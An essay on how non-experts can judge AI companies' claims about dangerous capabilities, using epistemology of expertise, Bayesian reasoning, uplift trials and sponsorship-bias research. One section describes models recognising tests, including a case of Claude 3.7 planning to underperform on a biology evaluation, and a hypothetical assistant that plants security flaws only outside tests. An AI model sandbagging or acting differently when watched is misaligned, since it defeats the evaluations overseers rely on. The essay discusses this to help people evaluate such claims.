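# How non-experts can weigh AI companies' claims about dangerous capabilities

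## The problem of judging experts whose work you cannot check

The companies that build the most capable AI models regularly tell the public what those models can and cannot do, including whether they can do dangerous things such as break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon. Very few people can check these claims, so everyone else has to decide how far to believe the companies. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem.

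A case from April 2026 illustrates this problem. Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. In the document it published with the model, Anthropic gave the large jump in capabilities as the reason. It gave a small group of partners access for security work. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The same week Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and one of the three researchers usually credited with pioneering modern deep learning, posted: "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion" (quoted in Telecomlive, *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*). Many people heard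 the claim secondhand. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, recounts that the columnist Thomas Friedman broke off from writing about the war with Iran to warn millions of New York Times readers about the model.

A reader who knows nothing about software security now has an announcement, an insult and perhaps a newspaper column. What should that reader believe?

### Hardwig, Goldman and blind trust

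A novice here means someone who cannot judge a claim in some field on its technical merits, however able they are in other fields. A heart surgeon is a novice about browser security, and so is a machine-learning researcher who has never worked on it.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburetor needs rebuilding. He argues that such beliefs can be rational. If a layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe something, the layperson has good reasons to believe it too. These reasons are odd because they don't help establish the claim itself. The case for a link between smoking and cancer gets no stronger when one more person learns that doctors have evidence for it. Hardwig accepts the uncomfortable consequence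 that it is sometimes irrational to think for yourself. Experts also rely on evidence they don't have for most of what they use. His example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom, he says, would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

In a 1991 paper, Hardwig called this sort of trust blind, or at one point "at least partially blind". This blindness matters most when experts disagree. In his earlier paper, Hardwig writes that a layperson facing divided experts must either suspend belief or settle the matter on some admittedly nonrational basis. But he allows that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, or who is lying or covering for colleagues. Such personal objections carry more weight from a layperson than from a fellow expert, since fellow experts can test the argument and will catch the bias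 anyway.

*Experts* (Goldman 2001) considers the case that Hardwig had more or less given up on, in which a novice hears two experts contradict each other. Goldman grants that the novice lacks the experts' own reasons, but argues that the novice may still have reasons to think one expert's are better than the other's. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is, without having an opinion about who committed the crime.

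Goldman's reply answers only part of Hardwig's worry. It shows that a novice can do better than chance, but the novice still depends on work that someone else may or may not have done properly. *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, by Miller and Freiman, describes Miller's earlier defence of Hardwig. Miller argued that scientists sometimes announce discoveries on defective evidence, and that a listener who knows only that they are honest and competent has the same information whether the evidence is good or bad.

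### Experts, and what a novice can check

Goldman defines an expert in a field as someone who has more true beliefs about it than the vast majority of people, fewer false ones, or both. The expert must also have a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, so being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Finally, the expert must be able to use this knowledge to answer new questions. By this definition, a person who is widely believed to be an expert may not be one.

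In *Experts*, Grundmann argues that being able to produce true beliefs about a subject does not make someone an expert in it. He gives the example of Max, who cannot do higher mathematics but has a world-famous mathematician friend who answers all his questions. Max can acquire any number of true mathematical beliefs this way without being a mathematician. Grundmann instead defines an expert as someone who has more of the relevant evidence than most people, reasons from it better, and is good enough at the subject as a result. AI companies employ people much like Max. A press officer who repeats what the research team said may be right about everything and still have nothing to add. Grundmann's definition also requires experts to have the evidence themselves, and this requirement is difficult to apply to AI.

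Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice cannot check whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can check it. An esoteric statement can be easy to understand. "The model found a flaw in every major web browser" is plain English, but most people who read it cannot check whether it is true. An esoteric statement can also become exoteric over time. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether the eclipse happens. Someone who repeatedly makes correct predictions of this kind must know something that other people do not, and a novice can recognize this without learning any astronomy.

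Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between experts, and does not pretend that the list is complete:

1. The arguments that each expert gives for one view and against the other may show, even to someone who cannot follow every step, which of them is able to answer objections.
2. Further experts may agree with one side.
3. People who are in a position to rate the experts may have done so, whether by direct appraisal or by awarding degrees and other credentials.
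4. An expert may have interests or biases that bear on the question.
5. An expert has a track record, good or bad, on earlier questions.

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that citizens need a way to judge whom to believe because they have to vote on policies that rest on science they cannot evaluate. She calls this second-order assessment and divides it into judgments of expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Speakers have expertise if they have both access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. They are honest if they report what they believe without selecting evidence in a misleading way; conflicts of interest and cherry-picked data count against them. They are epistemically responsible if they answer to other people who know the field. A speaker who dodges review by peers, or who keeps repeating a claim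 after a public refutation without replying to it, fails this last test. Anderson points out that a layperson can notice the missing reply without knowing who is right. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that ordinary people can use criteria like these reliably.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

Anderson's advice to laypeople, before the trustworthy experts reach a consensus, is to suspend judgment, and Hardwig's is much the same. That is not much help to somebody who runs a hospital's computers and has to decide this week whether to take a warning seriously. The alternative is to hold beliefs in degrees and let each piece of evidence push them up or down by a suitable amount. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes the amount. Its most convenient form uses odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4. For a claim $H$ and a piece of evidence $E$,

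$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it.

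Suppose one in five cars of a certain age has worn brakes, and a driver takes a car of that age to a mechanic who sells brake repairs. The mechanic recommends new brakes to 90 percent of the customers who need them and 30 percent of those who don't. If he recommends them to this driver, the likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the odds that the brakes are worn rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43 percent. The brakes are still more likely to be fine than worn. Suppose instead that the warning comes from a roadside inspector who has nothing to sell. He also catches 90 percent of worn brakes, but he gives a false warning to only 3 percent of cars with good ones. The ratio is then 30, and the probability rises to about 88 percent. A third mechanic tells every customer to buy new brakes. His ratio is 1, so the driver learns nothing from his recommendation, even when it is correct.

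The driver in this example judges the warning without looking at the brakes, by knowing how the speakers behave. Above all, the driver needs to know how often they would give the warning if it were false, which people tend to forget. Nobody has percentages like these for an AI company, but a reader can still ask whether the company would have made the same announcement if the model were less dangerous than it says. Even a rough answer is much better than none. A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again, as long as its ratio takes the first piece into account. If two friends heard about the brakes from the same mechanic, their warnings are not independent evidence.

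### Who is speaking

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as break into a computer network. They describe these tests in a system card, a document usually published with the model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview covers tests under the company's own safety policy, the model's cybersecurity skills, a broad assessment of its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its makers intend) and its welfare. In a risk report, a company argues from its evidence to a conclusion about how much danger its models pose. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or hold a model back. When a company announces that a model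 is below a threshold, it is therefore also announcing that it need not take those steps.

Outside evaluators test AI companies' models or review the companies' arguments about risk. METR, a nonprofit research group in California, is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the British government. Regulators and the agencies that protect national computer networks also make public statements.

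The critics and commentators include academics, such as LeCun and the computer scientist Cal Newport, as well as independent programmers and people in business. Outsiders don't always play down what the companies report. Simon Willison, an independent programmer, thought the restriction on Mythos sounded necessary. According to Telecomlive, LeCun's post was a reply to one by Aisle, an AI security company, which had claimed that smaller and cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had presented.

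### Why this is harder than climate science

Anderson applied her criteria to global warming and found them easy to use. A person with a high-school education, starting from Google and Wikipedia, could find the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which put the chance that human activity had caused most of the warming at 90 percent or more. They could also find a 2004 survey of the scientific literature in which 75 percent of the papers accepted human-caused warming or took it for granted and none rejected it, and a poll in which 97 percent of actively publishing climatologists agreed that human activity contributed significantly. Disputes were also public. When two critics attacked a well-known reconstruction of past temperatures, the US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed its substance. Other scientists then reached the same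 result by different methods.

No outsider can do this with a model that a company keeps on its own machines, unless the company lets the outsider in. Anderson assesses expertise by access to evidence as well as skill, but her scale, which runs from laypeople through PhDs in other fields to the winners of major prizes, measures only skill. That does little harm in climate science, where the people with the skill mostly have the data as well, but here an expert can have the skill without the access. LeCun's place at the top of the scale is good evidence that he understands how such models work, but no evidence that he had tried this one. In Goldman's terms, he is a witness with excellent eyesight, and the juror still needs to know whether he was at the scene. Anthropic's staff did have access to the model, but they work for the company whose claim is in question.

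Some of Anderson's warning signs also stop working. She counts it against scientists if they refuse to share data for no good reason. A company that has found unrepaired flaws in widely used software has an excellent reason, since publishing them would help attackers, but a company with a much weaker finding could give the same reason. She also counts it against scientists if they go to the press before making their case to other experts, but frontier labs routinely announce both solid and shaky results themselves. In both cases the likelihood ratio is somewhere near 1. Grundmann's recommended method doesn't work here either. He would have laypeople trust science as an institution that selects competent members through open competition, and then follow the consensus among those members; he thinks every other indicator is of marginal value. But there is no such community to poll about the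 abilities of one unreleased model.

Companies increasingly make these claims about models that nobody outside has used. In November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (the passage is reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release*, 2026). The report relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. In *模型太强而不敢发布*, the Chinese business journalist 刘 (2026) asked her readers whether this was a warning or marketing, but the material she could give them came largely from the companies. An OpenAI spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that might slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe. A few days earlier, OpenAI had chosen to publish,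 for the first time, some of its internal measurements of how well its models predict text.

A model's public release is a weaker test of claims about its dangers than the day of an eclipse is of an astronomer's prediction. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in June 2026, less than three months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use. Its safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it or asking it about sensitive biology. The public could therefore try a close relative of Mythos Preview on almost anything except the abilities in dispute.

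## What a claim about a dangerous capability asserts

Before deciding whether to believe a speaker, a reader needs to know what the speaker is claiming. Headlines about AI and biological weapons tend to run five claims together:

1. A model passed a test, such as a set of questions about handling viruses.
2. The model can do the dangerous task, or a large part of it, in the world.
3. People do better at the task with the model than without it. Researchers call the difference uplift.
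4. The resulting risk is high.
5. The risk is low enough for the company to release the model.

A person can consistently believe some of these and reject the rest. A model can get top marks on a virology test and still be useless to a beginner in a laboratory. A company can also release a model it considers dangerous because it trusts the filters around the model.

### The evidence each claim needs

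A claim about a test score is the easiest kind to establish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models already outscore experts on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) about biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. When the questions and the model are public, anyone with the skill can rerun the test. A reader should ask what the questions were, how human experts did on them, and who marked the answers.

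Doing the task in the world takes more than answering questions about it. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, warns that benchmarks miss much of the complexity of real settings. For hacking, testers can get fairly close to real conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its cyber tests. Nobody can responsibly do that with a biological weapon, so evaluators use harmless stand-ins or ask experts to grade written plans. Readers can ask the company for the closest thing to the real task that anyone has seen the model do, and how much people helped it.

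Measuring uplift requires comparing what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. If a model gives flawless instructions that anyone could have found on Wikipedia, the uplift is zero. The best evidence is a trial that randomly assigns people to work with or without the model. A reader should ask what resources the group without the model had, and who the participants were, since a beginner and a professor may gain very different amounts.

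The size of a risk depends on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is, and the likelihood depends on people as well as models. Someone has to want to cause the harm and have the materials, money and patience to do it. There is some evidence about such people. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. This is evidence that people with relevant training were using the models in worrying ways, but much weaker evidence that the models made a weapon more likely. Only one case in Anthropic's report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos,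 its most capable models, and that case concerned illicitly copying a model's abilities. A reader should ask who might do the harm, what else they would need, and how much the model changes their chances.

The claim that a model is safe enough to release is usually a claim about its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two names refer to the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable because it has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, but organizations must apply for access to Mythos. So a reader should ask which safeguards the company relies on, who has tried to break them, and whether they cover every user. The last question matters because a company may leave some users out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's own August 2026 risk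 report, describes one such gap. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025 but did not run them on its contractors' conversations until April 2026.

### "We cannot rule it out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. Its *System card* for the model reports virology and biology tests, probing by experts, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it could not rule out from this evidence that the model gave people enough help to require them.

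When a company says it can't rule out that its model could help someone build a weapon, it is mostly describing the limits of its tests. That is a weaker claim than saying the model could help, which is how many people would hear it. Similarly, a doctor may send a patient with chest pain to hospital without having diagnosed a heart attack, because her office examination can't rule one out and missing one would be terrible.

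A company can rule out a dangerous ability only with a test that a dangerous model would pass and a harmless one would fail. Once models get nearly everything right on the easier tests, those tests no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Those high scores are some evidence that models have improved, because weaker models used to fail. But a cautious company would also say "we cannot rule it out" about many models that turn out to be harmless, so the statement is only modest evidence that a model is dangerous. Readers can ask what result would have allowed the company to rule out the ability.

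Sixteen months later, Anthropic was still expressing uncertainty. It released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which summarizes its system cards for general readers, says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether any model gives significant help with known weapons. Anthropic therefore treats Mythos 5.1 as if it does, and describes this choice as conservative. But in the system card's own summary, Anthropic writes that it judges the model to have this capability. The policy is the same in both documents, but someone who read only the system card would be more confident that the model has the capability.

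### How much evidence is enough

Calling a capability "dangerous" is partly a value judgment, for a reason the philosopher Richard Rudner gave in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

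Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept any hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is about right, and has had to decide when to stop checking. Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found the same problem much earlier in research. Pathologists who examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline slides, and a mistake in either direction had consequences for public health or for industry. Douglas held that values may help set how much evidence is enough, but that wanting a chemical to be safe is not evidence that it is.

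Jeffrey's advice would still help here. Anthropic describes the catastrophic risk from chemical and biological misuse of Mythos 5.1, with safeguards in place, as "low but not negligible". Two readers could agree with that description even if one takes it to mean a chance of one in a hundred and the other a chance of one in a million.

Filters involve a trade-off between the two kinds of error. A filter that blocks too little may help an attacker, and one that blocks too much gets in the way of medical research. Anthropic's own example of such research is captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in fields such as virology and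 toxicology. Anthropic's staff know far more than the public about how often the filter errs, but they have no special authority on how many delayed research projects are worth a given reduction in the chance of an epidemic. Non-experts, who could catch the disease, have at least as good a claim to an opinion on that.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

By 2026, Anthropic was using two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. In November the company also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

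A model below CB-2 can still help attackers who are not beginners. When Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below that line in June, it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The wording of the threshold had also changed shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms and policies, the earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The new version requires that a model be able to functionally replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, and perhaps it was, but the new threshold seems harder to meet, and it is not clear that Mythos 5 would have stayed below the old one. Anyone who hears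 that a model "did not cross the threshold" should ask who wrote the threshold and when they last changed it.

The evidence on Mythos 5.2 came largely from an exercise in which people used the model to work on two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overrating how new its ideas were.

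Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2. But he complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have counted as crossing it, and he doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The complaint is fair, and Anthropic does give such a number for its threshold on automating AI research. There it uses an internal test built from engineering problems that its staff had solved. It estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score 85 percent, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8. Outsiders can at least see how far the model is from that score, though they can't rerun the test.

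### A trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public attempt to measure uplift in a real biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. No one taught either group how to do the work, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

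The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with the models did so (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent). On its face, this result contradicts the inference from benchmarks that AI was enabling amateurs to do the work of virologists. Participants with the models struggled particularly with assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

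But "no significant difference" is a weak finding when almost everybody fails. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without the models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they found, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So if the models had doubled the odds, the trial would still have shown no significant difference 64 percent of the time. If the models had done nothing, it would have shown none about 95 percent of the time, assuming the usual statistical standard. A reader who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should therefore favour "no effect" by about 95 to 64, or roughly 3 to 2.

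The rest of the data point to a small benefit. Participants with the models did better at growing cells (69 percent succeeded, against 55 percent) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers fitted a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced success, to 2.6. That upper limit makes a dramatic uplift unlikely for these people and these models.

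The trial by Hong and colleagues is much weaker evidence about the models of December 2026, which are several generations newer, although it does show that benchmark scores can greatly overstate how much a model helps in practice. It is weaker still as evidence about skilled users, because the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They suggest that experts may gain more, since an expert can ask a precise question and notice a wrong answer. The Mythos 5.2 exercise offers some support for this, but its evidence consists of participants' impressions and graders' estimates, which are weaker than a comparison with a control group. A trial of beginners has almost no bearing on CB-2, which concerns the replacement of top experts. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, and they warn against using their results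 as an estimate of the worst case.

Some biologists think people overestimate laboratory skill as a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge, which people normally gain through practice, may create false security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells without a mentor, though this was supposed to require one, but assembling DNA and producing the virus was much harder than the experts had predicted.

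### Why a failed test proves little

If a model completes a task under fair conditions, it can do that task. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have got the best out of it. A model's results depend on its instructions, its tools, the number of attempts and the amount of computing the tester pays for. In one test of how well Mythos 5.1 designs RNA sequences, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A determined state program could use thousands of times as much. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, the teams reported serious problems with the software around the model, which the system card does not necessarily attribute to the model itself, so someone with better software might get further with the same model.

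The first thing to ask about a reassuring test result is how hard the testers tried to bring out the capability. It also helps to know whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode. The paper reproduces reasoning that Claude 3.7 wrote after reading that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. The model first planned to give some wrong answers to stay under 50 percent, then reasoned that this might be a test of its ethics and submitted the correct ones.

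They also give an example in which a company thinks it equally likely that its new coding assistant is trustworthy or that it will sometimes plant security flaws on purpose. Suppose an untrustworthy assistant would plant a flaw in a random 1 percent of tasks. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tests without being caught is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so a clean record brings the odds that it is untrustworthy below 1 in 20,000. Suppose instead that it can recognize tests and behaves perfectly during them. A clean record is then certain whether or not the assistant is trustworthy, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds are still even after 1,000 tests. The same arithmetic applies to a model that hides an ability during tests.

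Claude 3.7's final answers were right, and its reasoning is no evidence that any company's published biology scores are too low. But evaluators can no longer assume that models can't recognise a test. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often distinguish tests from real use even when it didn't say so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its argument about misaligned behaviour, that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Readers can ask whether evaluators looked for signs of this awareness, and what they did if they found any.

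### Models nobody else can use

Claims about dangerous capabilities are harder to weigh when the company has not released the model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built Model 2, a system more capable than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Outsiders could not rerun even a public benchmark on it without Anthropic's permission, so every larger claim about what the model could do, or whom it could help, relied on results that only the company and its chosen reviewers had seen.

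This affects warnings as much as reassurances. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that the labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early training data on future models months ahead, so they are often warning about progress that no one else can see. A user who finds today's chatbot unimpressive has therefore learned little about whether such a warning is true. If the company never releases the model, the public can't compare the claim with the model at all.

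## What the speaker gains or loses by the claim

When only a company and its chosen reviewers have seen a model, a reader can still ask what the company gains if people believe its claims. Goldman points out that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. For example, a reader who knows no virology can still learn that Anthropic sells access to Claude.

A speaker has a conflict of interest if they would benefit from being believed even if the claim is false. The benefit is usually money, but it can also be votes, research funding or the satisfaction of winning an old argument.

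An interest in a claim can lead a speaker to lie. It can also bias a sincere speaker, who believes the claim but would have read the evidence differently with nothing at stake. Goldman gives the example of an expert witness whom defence lawyers hire regularly. Her reputation depends on giving strong testimony each time, but she may believe all of it. When LeCun called the Mythos announcement "self-delusion", he was accusing Anthropic of bias, not lying.

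A speaker who sincerely believes a claim may still be biased. If a friend at a frontier lab tells you that everyone there is frightened of the new model, that is good evidence that the lab's warning about it isn't a marketing trick. But an ambiguous test result may look dangerous to people who joined the lab because they thought AI was dangerous, and safe to people who have spent a year working towards a release date.

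### How much money distorts drug research

Nobody has measured how much AI companies' interests distort what they report, but medical researchers have studied the same problem for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that they can do this because most reports of clinical trials state who paid, and trials within one area of medicine are often similar enough to compare.

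Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. Analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, and those sponsored by companies only 5 percent. Deciding whether a drug is worth its price leaves a lot of room for judgment. Two years later, the same researchers softened their conclusions after comparing analyses of six cancer drugs.

Later, much larger studies found the same pattern. In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, Xie and Zhou (2022) examined 8,192 economic analyses of treatments for many diseases. Industry had paid for about 30 percent of the analyses. The odds of putting the cost of an extra year of healthy life below $50,000 were about twice as high for those analyses as for the rest.

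Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the standard source on industry sponsorship in treatment research, is a 2017 review that pooled 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 27 percent more often than other studies did, and favourable overall conclusions 34 percent more often. Some of this gap may not reflect bias, since companies presumably prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising. Cochrane nevertheless concludes that there is an industry bias that the standard checks for flawed methods can't explain.

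The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of those checks, and better on blinding (keeping participants or staff from knowing who got which treatment). A drug company can use sound methods and still get a good result by choosing the question, for instance by comparing its drug with a weak rival. An AI company can likewise run its tests properly but choose which ones to run.

Cochrane also found that conclusions matched results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies. For a novice, this suggests the easy habit of looking at the numbers in a system card before reading the company's summary of them.

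Publishing more detail may not solve the problem. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. When industry alone paid, 92 percent favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 80 percent when others shared the cost. Trials with a full protocol available favoured the sponsor about as often as those without one available.

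A reader who threw out every sponsored drug study because of these distortions would lose a lot of good evidence. AI companies may well distort more than drug companies do, since no regulator goes through their raw data before a model goes on sale.

### Why an interest doesn't refute a claim

A speaker who stands to gain from a claim is more likely to make it even if it is false, so the fact that they made it is weaker evidence that it is true.

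A company's claim about a dangerous capability is weaker evidence if the company would gain by making it even when it was false. Suppose a company whose model had a dangerous hacking ability would announce it 90 percent of the time. If the company had nothing to gain, it might still announce the ability by mistake 15 percent of the time when the model lacked it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.15, or 6. If the announcement would attract customers, the company might make it 60 percent of the time when the model lacked the ability, and the ratio would fall to 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A reader who initially put the chance that the model had the ability at 20 percent should raise it to 60 percent in the first case and about 27 percent in the second.

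The company's interest in making the claim greatly weakens the announcement as evidence, but the reader should still move slightly towards believing it. Even if the company would have said the same thing whether or not the model had the ability, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader would stay at 20 percent. "They would say that" is not by itself a reason to go lower, which would take some evidence that the model lacks the ability.

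*Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of the online companion to a book against building superhuman AI, argues that whether it is profitable to talk about a danger has no effect on whether the danger is real. It advises readers to ignore the executives and study the arguments about AI. That is sound advice for people who can follow the arguments, but a novice who wants to know whether a particular model can hack a bank has little except testimony to go on, and the speaker's motives affect how much that testimony should be trusted.

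A company's interests also affect what readers can infer from its silence. If a company would profit from announcing a new hacking ability and doesn't mention one, its model probably doesn't have it. Silence about safeguard failures is much weaker evidence that the safeguards worked if the company would lose by admitting a failure.

### The argument that fear sells

People often use this cue to dismiss AI companies' warnings altogether. Left-wing critics popularized the argument, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance later made versions of it. Those who hold it would put it roughly like this:

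1. To call a model dangerous is to call it powerful.
2. Customers and investors pay for power. A new model costs billions of dollars to build and may bring in billions more, so everything a company publishes about it is advertising.
3. Hardly anyone can check these claims, so exaggerating is safe.
4. Fear is useful in other ways. It encourages rules that only rich companies can afford to follow, and it distracts the public from the harm that AI already does.
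5. The companies would therefore issue the same warnings whether or not they were true, and nobody should learn anything from them.

The first premise is plausible for hacking. A model that finds flaws in browsers is useful to anyone who has to protect one, and Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview for that purpose. The premise is much less plausible for biological weapons, since very few paying customers want help with those, and the filters the danger requires get in the way of customers doing ordinary research. It fails almost completely when a company reports losing control of its own software, because businesses don't usually want to buy a product that ignores instructions.

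Defenders of the companies have three main replies. One is that the warnings are older than the companies. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* notes that researchers with no product to sell were warning about smarter-than-human AI years earlier, and that some of them told Sam Altman and Elon Musk that starting OpenAI was a bad idea. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This history is good evidence that nobody invented the general worry to sell chatbots, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a company has exaggerated what one model did in one test in 2026. Altman also had some stake in the claim in 2015, since he helped found OpenAI later that year and presented it as a safer way to build the technology.

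A second reply is that the largest technology companies mostly play the risk down. In 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that he was not at all worried about the arrival of human-level AI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, compared the technology to a microwave oven. If fear sold AI, we would expect both men to use it. One could answer that Microsoft and Nvidia already had all the attention they needed, while a young lab had to persuade investors that it was building something extraordinary. But Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI grew, and the fear-sells argument gives no reason to expect that from a company with more to sell. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of inconsistent statements by AI leaders compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, sets his early warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" beside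 his later prediction that it would change the world less than people think.

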